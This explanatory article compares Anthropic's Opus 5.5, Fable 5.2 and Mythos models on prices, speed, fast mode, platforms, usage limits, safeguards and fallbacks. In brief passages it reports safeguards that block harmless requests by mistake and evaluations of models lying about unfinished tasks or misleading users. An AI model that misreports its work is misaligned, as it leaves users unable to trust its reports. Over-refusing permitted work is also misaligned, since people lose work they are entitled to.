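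These figures assume that Opus 5.5 consults the adviser on every task. If it gets stuck and needs help on only one task in four, the average cost is $5.15, about 10% more than without an adviser. The arrangement therefore works best when the cheaper model detects that it is stuck. Otherwise it wastes money on unneeded advice or continues in the wrong direction without help.

The amount of text Fable reads affects the cost more than the length of its advice. Near the end of the job, the full context could be about 350,000 tokens, which would cost $2.80 to read without a cache. Two such consultations would make the job more expensive than using Fable 5.2 from the start. Caching lowers the cost of later consultations, but Fable can't use Opus 5.5's cache, so the first one still costs at least the full input price.

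The same problem arises when a customer hands the whole job to Fable halfway through. Aleinikov also warns that switching models doesn't preserve all of the first model's reasoning, so Fable may have to redo some of it.

Trying Opus 5.5 first costs $4.70, plus $8.40 to start over with Fable if it fails. If a test can detect failures cheaply, this costs less on average than going straight to Fable as long as Opus 5.5 succeeds more than 56% of the time. At an 80% success rate, the average cost is $6.38.

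The roles can also be reversed, with Fable directing cheaper models that do most of the work. Franzen quotes Matt Lee, an engineer at the software company Datadog, who compares Fable 5.2 to an incident commander who sends faster models to gather information. If Fable 5.2 handled a fifth of the tokens in the long coding job and Opus 5.5 the rest, in the same mix, the job would cost $5.44. The real bill would be somewhat higher, because both models would have to read some of the same text.

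## How much faster is Opus 5.5, and where can it be used?

Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 produces output more than 30% faster than Opus 5. The time saved on a job also depends on how much the model writes and how long its tools take. Customers can use Opus 5.5 on the same cloud platforms as Opus 5, and subscribers got higher usage limits.

### What does "30% faster" mean?

As Oberoi reports it, the claim is about how quickly the model generates text. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second, so a 30% increase would bring Opus 5.5 to about 69, or roughly 50 English words per second.

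A 30% increase in speed cuts the time needed to write the same text by 23%, because 1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77. A 1,000-token answer would take 14.6 seconds instead of 18.9.

No one seems to have independently measured Opus 5.5's speed, so the 30% figure comes only from Anthropic. The 52.8 figure is also only a rough baseline, since an online model's speed can change with demand.

If the number of tokens changes as well, the effect on writing time is

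new writing time ÷ old writing time = (new tokens ÷ old tokens) ÷ 1.3

| Output tokens compared with Opus 5 | Writing time compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| A third fewer | 49% less |
| 10% fewer | 31% less |
| The same | 23% less |
| 30% more | The same |
| 63% more | 25% more |

Based on the Artificial Analysis index, the first row roughly represents customers who keep the default settings on both models. They would wait about half as long with Opus 5.5. The last row uses the token counts that Digital Matters reported for max effort. At these speeds, Opus 5.5 would probably take longer than Opus 5, writing for 29 minutes per task instead of 23.

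### How long does a whole job take?

A higher output speed doesn't shorten some of the things an agent spends time on, such as running tests, loading web pages and waiting for each response to begin. If the long coding job from earlier, with its 100,000 output tokens, also needed 20 minutes for its tools, it would take about 52 minutes on Opus 5 and 44 on Opus 5.5, a reduction of only 14%. If Opus 5.5 also needed 20% fewer tokens and 20% less tool time, it would finish in 35 minutes, 31% less than Opus 5.

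Taking fewer steps can save more time than writing faster, because each step avoided removes a wait for the tool and another for the model's next response. Oberoi reports that a tester at GitHub, the software hosting company, found that Opus 5.5 solved more terminal tasks than Opus 5 did, in less than half the steps.

In the early tester's audit of 200,000 lines of code, the time fell by a factor of at least 6.7. The lower token count and the 30% difference in speed together explain a factor of only 3.25 (2.5 × 1.3), so something else must have at least halved the remaining time. Opus 5.5 may have spent less time waiting for tools or run more of the work in parallel.

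Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* also describe message threads, a trial feature available since November 2 that keeps a conversation on Anthropic's server. Each request then only has to send what is new, so responses in long conversations start sooner.

### Fast mode

Customers who want still more speed can pay for fast mode, which produces output up to 2.5 times faster. For Opus 5.5 it costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard price. Anthropic's developer guide *Fast mode* explains that the model is the same and its answers are equally good. Fast mode mainly speeds up the writing, so a customer may wait just as long for the first word.

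Opus 5 also has a fast mode, at $10 and $50, so Opus 5.5's is 20% cheaper. Anthropic introduced the $10 and $50 rates with Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a modest but tangible improvement*, they were a third of what fast mode had cost on earlier models, which implies earlier prices of about $30 and $150.

The table below compares the options for the coding job with 20 minutes of tool time, assuming the full 2.5-fold speed, equal token counts and cache prices that also double.

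| Model and speed | Cost | Writing time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, standard | $7.13 | 32 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Opus 5, fast | $14.25 | 13 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Opus 5.5, standard | $4.70 | 24 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Opus 5.5, fast | $9.40 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

Fast mode on Opus 5.5 doubles the bill and shortens the job by a third. The customer pays an extra $4.70 to save almost 15 minutes, or about $19 per hour saved. That is a good deal if an engineer is waiting for the result, but a waste of money if the job runs overnight. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick rounds of changes, and standard speed for long unattended jobs.

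Fast mode doubles the cost of a job, which more than cancels the typical saving from switching to Opus 5.5. If a typical job costs 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, running it in fast mode costs 20% more than on Opus 5 at standard speed (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). Lowering the effort setting is a cheaper way to get answers sooner.

It's best to turn fast mode on at the start of a conversation. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code warns that the first switch means paying the full fast-mode input price for everything in the conversation so far. With 350,000 tokens of context, that is $2.80, compared with 7 cents to read the same text from the standard cache. The two speeds have separate caches, so switching back and forth adds to the cost.

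Fast mode wasn't available everywhere at launch, and it still isn't:

- **September 22:** Anthropic offered it as a preview on its own API and in Claude Code.
- **October 15:** The preview ended, and customers no longer had to request access. Anthropic also added Microsoft Foundry, for models hosted on Microsoft's own cloud.
- **October 22:** Anthropic added a new version of its Google Cloud service, which it runs itself.

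Amazon Bedrock wasn't among the platforms that gained fast mode. Claude Code restricts fast mode more than the API does, and doesn't offer it to people who connect through Bedrock, Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS. Customers can't combine fast mode with the half-price batch discount, which makes sense because batch customers have agreed to wait.

Fast mode has its own usage limits. When a developer's software reaches them, it gets an error and has to try again. Claude Code instead continues at standard speed and price until fast mode is available again.

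### Which platforms had it at launch?

Many companies prefer to use AI models through the cloud provider that already handles their data and billing. On September 22, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on its own API and through the three largest providers:

- **Amazon:** Bedrock, and Claude Platform on AWS, which gives Amazon's customers access to Anthropic's API
- **Google:** Google Cloud
- **Microsoft:** Foundry

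Digital Matters reports that the model also started rolling out that day in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to customers on the Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans.

Opus 5 was already available on the same clouds as Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's release notes for July 24, so any press report that credited Opus 5.5 with wider cloud availability was wrong. AWS (2026) announced in July that customers could use Opus 5 through both of its services, and Anthropic's August 31 rate card listed Opus 5 prices for all three cloud providers.

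Claude Code switched to Opus 5.5 by default, except on Foundry, so some people started using the model without choosing to. For example, Vonk runs an automatic scan of AI news every morning, and the scan was already running on Opus 5.5 when it reported the model's release on September 23.

An earlier version of the tool that lets a model operate a computer still works with Opus 5.5 on Bedrock, but not on Anthropic's API or Google Cloud. Developers on those two platforms have to update programs that use it.

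### What does it cost to keep the data in one region?

Anthropic charges 10% more for requests that must be processed in the United States, which brings Opus 5.5 to $4.40 for input and $22 for output. According to Digital Matters, the surcharge applies to every token price, so cache reads cost 22 cents.

Cloud providers have similar surcharges. The August rate card predates Opus 5.5, but it shows the surcharges for Opus 5, and the new model probably has the same ones:

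| Where the processing happens | Surcharge on Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 input and output at the same surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry, worldwide | None | $4 and $20 |
| Bedrock, chosen region | 10% | $4.40 and $22 |
| Google Cloud, chosen region | 10% | $4.40 and $22 |
| AWS GovCloud, for US government work | 20% | $4.80 and $24 |

The GovCloud prices matter only if Amazon offers Opus 5.5 there. Digital Matters lists worldwide, US, EU, Australian and Japanese options on Bedrock at launch, but not GovCloud. The rate card has only worldwide prices for Foundry.

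A company that already paid the surcharge for US-only processing on Opus 5 still gets the full 20% price cut. One that moves from worldwide processing on Opus 5 to US-only processing on Opus 5.5 pays 12% less per input or output token, and saves 34% on a typical workload instead of 40%.

Discounts can also depend on the platform. The August card lists batch prices for Opus 5 on Bedrock but no cache prices for batch jobs, so customers there apparently couldn't combine the two discounts as they could on Anthropic's API. It lists no batch prices for Foundry. For a company with a large overnight job, losing the 50% batch discount would cost much more than a 10% regional surcharge.

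### What did subscribers get?

At launch, people on the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans could use Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's apps. The Free plan didn't include it.

Prices for individual plans were the same in late November as in July, according to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*. Pro costs $17 a month when billed annually, and the $200 plan is now called Ultra.

The 40% saving doesn't apply directly to a plan with a fixed fee, but the amount of work the plan allows can change. Anthropic sets five-hour and weekly usage limits, and it raised the five-hour limits when it released the model. The blogger claudenews (2026) puts the increase at 20% in *The part that actually matters in Claude Opus 5.5*, commenting on an article by the technology site ZDNET.

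How much more work this allows depends on how Anthropic counts usage. If it counts only tokens and Opus 5.5 needs 10% fewer per task, a subscriber can do a third more tasks in a five-hour period (1.2 ÷ 0.9). If it counts each task in proportion to its API cost, which is 40% lower, a subscriber can do twice as many (1.2 ÷ 0.6). Anthropic says that the model affects how fast a subscriber reaches the limit, so the actual increase may be between these two figures.

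A higher five-hour limit is less useful to people who usually reach the weekly limit first. Also, if the limit counts tokens, a model that writes 30% faster and works continuously uses up a 20% larger allowance about 8% sooner than the slower model would use up the original one, though it gets more done in that time.

Token prices matter to subscribers who buy usage credits, which pay for work beyond what the plan includes. Fast mode uses these credits even when the subscriber hasn't reached the plan's limits. On Team and Enterprise plans, an account owner has to enable fast mode first.

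According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Max and Team plans have also included monthly API credits since October 7. Max subscribers get $100 a month to run their own apps and agents. That would pay for about 21 of the long coding jobs on Opus 5.5, compared with 14 on Opus 5, so these subscribers do benefit from the lower prices.

### Does the release contradict Anthropic's call to slow down?

Ten days before the article, Vonk had written about Anthropic's call for the AI industry to slow down. Anthropic then released a model that was cheaper and faster than its predecessor, only two months after releasing that one, and raised subscribers' usage limits. This looks inconsistent, because lower prices and higher limits encourage people to use AI more, and a strong new model puts pressure on competitors to respond.

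Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that Opus 5.5 is the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier". Outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and the nonprofit METR, tested the model before release. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 got the best result so far on its main test of model behaviour, which uses thousands of simulated situations, and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to undo. The company also broadened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, but acknowledges that these tests still have limits.

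According to Anthropic's product page, Opus 5.5 is the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. They cover cybersecurity, biology and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Claudenews was unimpressed by the safety rhetoric but thought the measures sounded sensible.

These measures reasonably address whether Opus 5.5 is safe enough to release, but they don't really address the objection about pace, because a well-tested model can still speed up the competition. The safeguards against distillation partly address that objection by making it harder for other companies to catch up by copying.

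A better defence would be that Opus 5.5 mostly makes existing abilities cheaper. Anthropic's claim that it performs at Fable 5.1's level on most work supports this. But Anthropic also calls Opus 5.5 "the new leading model" in the same announcement, and its lead on the hardest coding tests suggests that it extended what models can do, at least a little.

Anthropic could also argue that it asked the whole industry to slow down and never promised to do so alone. If one company stops while its rivals continue, it loses customers and influence, and the frontier may advance almost as fast. This position is consistent, but every other developer can use the same argument to keep releasing models.

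## Which work still calls for Fable or Mythos?

Fable is worth trying on long, open-ended technical projects and on tasks that Opus 5.5 fails. Mythos is for cybersecurity and biology work that the other models' safeguards block. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most other demanding work.

In September, Mythos differed from Opus 5.5 mainly in what Anthropic allowed it to do. Opus 5.5 was about as capable in Anthropic's tests, even in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 moved ahead again in November.

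### Who can use Mythos?

Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 at the same price, but customers need Anthropic's approval to use it. At launch on September 1, only a set of US organisations had access, according to the technology site tbreak.

Customers can now apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which is for security professionals, or the Life Sciences Verification Program, which is for biology and medical researchers.

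Anthropic widened the first of these on October 6. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it previously covered only Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Sonnet 5, with a single level of access. It now has three levels and covers Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models. Anyone on a paid plan can apply, including a self-employed security researcher on the $20 Pro plan.

After a company that uses the API is approved, it still has to choose which of its workspaces get access, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*.

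Most security teams may not need to apply. Anthropic lets all customers use its ordinary models to review code for security, find vulnerabilities in their own software, fix known problems and sort through security alerts. But the safeguards may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

### How did Opus 5.5 compare with Mythos 5.1?

The Mythos 5.1 system card reported that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5, the current Opus at the time, on almost all the cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, the Opus 5.5 system card showed that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation it reported.

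Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 has scores for three relevant tests. CVE Rediscovery tests whether a model can find known software flaws again, and another tests whether it can design proteins that attach to a chosen target.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
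| Protein design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on all three, but the page gives no error margins, and gaps of three or four points could be luck. It is probably safer to call the two models level than to say Opus 5.5 is ahead.

In biology, Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. It judged that Opus 5.5 could help someone make a known type of biological or chemical weapon, but not a new type. Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

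Opus 5.5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5.1 in AI research and development. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's own researchers and engineers. Mythos 5.1 was slightly better at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. For that test, Anthropic used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training.

In September, access mattered more than capability. A security team with Mythos 5.1 could analyse malware without constant interruptions, while a team with the standard Opus 5.5 might not have been able to, even though the model had the necessary skill.

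After the October 6 change, approved security teams could use Opus 5.5 with looser safeguards, and its list prices for input and output were 60% lower than those of Mythos 5.1. Based on these tests, they had little reason left to pay for Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5.2 gave them one again on November 9. It leads Opus 5.5 by more than eight points on both cyber tests. In biology, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from the system card in which teams worked with the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz calls the improvement modest and agrees with Anthropic that the model is still below the higher biology threshold.

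Outside the restricted fields, Mythos seems to offer almost nothing that Fable doesn't. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on. A company that doesn't work in security or biology would gain little from applying for access to Mythos.

### Why did Opus 5.5 get safeguards like Fable's?

Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to models that could do more damage if misused. In July, it judged that Opus 5 posed no more biological or chemical risk than Mythos 5, and gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8. Anthropic hadn't trained Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity. Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model* reports that the company expected Opus 5's filters to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

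That approach was harder to defend for Opus 5.5, because Opus now matched Mythos 5.1 in cybersecurity. If Anthropic had kept the lighter safeguards, anyone who found Fable's too strict could have switched to a cheaper, equally capable model.

The filters also matter because Opus 5.5 complies with requests fairly readily. In agent tests without the filters, it assisted with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

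Opus 5.5 has the same biology safeguards as Fable. Its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as Opus 5's but are about as hard to get around as Fable 5.1's. Anthropic has also made Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards more cautious than usual for now, while it works on reducing the number of harmless requests they block by mistake.

Customers who move from Opus 5 should therefore expect more interruptions in security work, even if their requests stay the same. In biology, the change is probably smaller than the July figure suggests, because Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filters in August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut blocks by about 85%. Work that could also be used for harm, such as some virology and toxicology, stayed off limits.

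The tiers also differ in data storage. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. According to Verdict, general access to Opus 5, like earlier Opus models, had no such requirement. This difference could matter more than price to a hospital or law firm. Anthropic is developing a system that stores the monitored text on the customer's infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day storage.

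### What happens when a safeguard blocks a request?

In most Claude apps, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have the same fallbacks as in Anthropic's benchmark runs. Opus 4.8 takes over in cybersecurity and Opus 5 in biology, so the customer still gets an answer, but from an older and usually weaker model.

Customers can turn off automatic switching in the settings. According to Anthropic, the conversation then pauses after a block, and the user can reword the message or choose a less capable model. Pausing makes sense for someone who is at the keyboard and thinks the block was a mistake. Automatic switching is usually better for a long overnight job, because otherwise the agent could sit idle until morning.

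Developers who use the API have to set up fallbacks themselves. A company that replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and skips this step may see more requests fail. The easiest method is to let the server retry automatically, which works on Anthropic's own API and one version of its Google Cloud service. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as fallbacks for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and Sonnet 5 as a fallback for Sonnet 5.5.

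### What does a fallback answer cost?

The customer pays the fallback model's prices for the answer, and sometimes also pays for the blocked attempt. If the block comes before the first model produces any output, Anthropic charges for the attempt when the reason was biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models, but not when it was cybersecurity. Anthropic says this list may change as it measures how often its filters make mistakes.

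Switching models normally means storing the whole conversation in a new cache, which could make a fallback much more expensive. Anthropic prevents this with a fallback credit. According to the June version of its guide to the credit, the retry costs the same as if the conversation had been on the fallback model from the start.

Suppose a conversation has 100,000 tokens in the cache, and the customer adds a 1,000-token question and gets a 1,000-token answer. At list prices, that turn would cost:

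| Who answers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 4.5 cents |
| Fable 5.2 | 7.0 cents |
| Opus 5 as fallback, with the credit | 8.1 cents |
| Opus 5 as fallback, without the credit | 65.6 cents |

The credit saves more than 57 cents here. Even with the credit, the customer pays 80% more for Opus 5's answer than for one from Opus 5.5, because every type of token costs more on Opus 5. The fallback also costs slightly more than an answer from Fable 5.2, whose cache reads are much cheaper. If biology caused the block, the refused attempt on Opus 5.5 would presumably add another 2.5 cents.

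These amounts are small for a single question, but they could add up for a company whose agents often trigger the filters. The credit also doesn't apply to batch jobs or to requests that Haiku 5.5 refuses.

### What has changed since September?

Anthropic has filled in the cheaper end of the range and lowered Fable's prices. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists these prices per million tokens, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the default effort:

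| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read | Default effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.20 | high |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5 | $0.20 | medium |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.10 | high |
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 | medium |

Mythos 5.2 has the same input and output prices as Fable 5.2.

Sonnet 5.5's cache reads cost half as much as Sonnet 5's, which makes long agent jobs cheaper even if the model uses just as many tokens. Sonnet 5.5 runs at high effort by default, which narrows the cost gap with Opus 5.5. With both models at their default settings, choosing Sonnet may save less than half.

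Haiku 5.5 is in a different price class. For short prompts, its input and output cost a fortieth of Opus 5.5's.

Every Fable token price fell by 20% with version 5.2, so the same tokens cost 20% less than on Fable 5.1 whatever the mix. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the new models produce output up to 30% faster. The price gap between Fable and Opus has changed several times since the summer:

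| From | Models compared | Fable's input and output prices | Fable's cache reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Fable 5 and Opus 5 | 2 times Opus | 2 times Opus |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | 2 times Opus | half of Opus |
| September 22 | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | 2.5 times Opus | 1.25 times Opus |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 2 times Opus | same as Opus |

After Opus 5.5 launched, Fable looked unusually expensive for only seven weeks. For the same number of tokens, Fable 5.2 now costs at most twice as much as Opus 5.5, and less than that for jobs that reread a lot of text.

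Actual bills may differ by more than these ratios, because Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium.

### Where does Anthropic recommend starting?

Anthropic currently advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most workloads. It suggests Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and long agent jobs, or when Opus 5.5 still falls short at higher effort in the customer's own tests.

In the summer, Anthropic's *Claude models explained* recommended almost the opposite. It advised customers to start with the most intelligent model they could get and lower the effort to save money, arguing that a stronger model often needs fewer steps. It also pointed out that when a smaller model fails, it's hard to know whether the model or the customer's setup caused the failure.

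The newer advice makes sense now that Opus 5.5 is close to Fable 5.1 and much cheaper, but the point about setup is still useful. If Opus 5.5 keeps failing a task, trying the task once on Fable can show whether a better model would help. If Fable fails in the same way, the problem may be a missing file or an unclear instruction, which paying for Fable on every task wouldn't fix.

It may also be a mistake to raise Opus 5.5 to max effort before trying Fable, because Fable 5.2 costs less on FrontierCode at high effort, as *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports. A sensible order for hard coding jobs would be Opus 5.5 at medium, then at high, then Fable 5.2 at high.

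### What does Fable add?

Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as a model for loosely defined projects that can take days. It checks its own work and can coordinate hundreds of helper agents, sometimes more than a thousand. During testing, it solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices. It also took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

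Few customers have problems like these. Anthropic's benchmark results better show where an ordinary company might notice a difference. Fable leads Opus 5.5 by about 16 points in scientific computing and 25 in simulated robotics. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, it scored 41.3%, nearly double Opus 5.5's 21.3%, but its lead in operating a computer is only about two points. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable scored five points higher against a marking scheme, but Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher Elo rating. A company that mostly needs reports and spreadsheets may not get much for the higher price.

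Early users praise Fable 5.2's judgment more than its speed. One customer tested it by having it fill in a financial model from a company's annual report, using a template with no instructions for how to treat one of the figures. Fable worked out the treatment from the cell formatting and found that the regional numbers didn't add up to the reported total. It scored 91% on this customer's evaluation, compared with 86% for the next best model, or about a third fewer errors.

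Another customer asked several models to write database queries about countries' debts. All the queries ran without an error message. Fable's returned the expected results, but those from two other models gave totals five to eight times too high. Such a mistake is dangerous because it is easy to miss without checking the numbers.

Anthropic chose these comments for its own website, and neither customer names the competing models. The comments show what Fable 5.2 can do, but not that Opus 5.5 would have failed.

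Fable 5.2 may also be easier to trust on long unattended jobs. Gangwar reports that it is less inclined to mislead users than Opus 5.5, and less likely than earlier models to lie about unfinished tasks or omit important information. These results also come from Anthropic. But the extra honesty is worth paying for when an agent works for two days and the customer sees only its final report.

Anthropic also claimed in its summer guide that larger models such as Fable have more "wisdom, creativity, and writing skills" than similar benchmark scores suggest. This is hard to test, though it fits the experience Every's reviewers had with Fable 5.1. Writers and designers should probably try both models on a few of their own projects.

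These are reasonable starting points for the current models:

| Work | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, labelling and extracting data in bulk | Haiku 5.5 | By far the cheapest, and the fastest |
| Customer service and everyday coding | Sonnet 5.5 | Faster than Opus 5.5, at half the token price |
| Most long coding jobs and professional work | Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's default choice |
| Open-ended research, projects lasting days, or tasks Opus 5.5 fails | Fable 5.2 | Largest lead on this kind of work |
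| Malware analysis and testing exploits | Opus 5.5 with approved cyber access, then Mythos 5.2 | Standard safeguards may block the work, and Mythos costs twice as much for input and output |
| Biology research that Fable's safeguards block | Mythos 5.2 | Available through the life sciences program |

Customers can use different models for different kinds of work. A software company could use Haiku to sort bug reports, Opus 5.5 to fix most of the bugs, and Fable for the few that remain.
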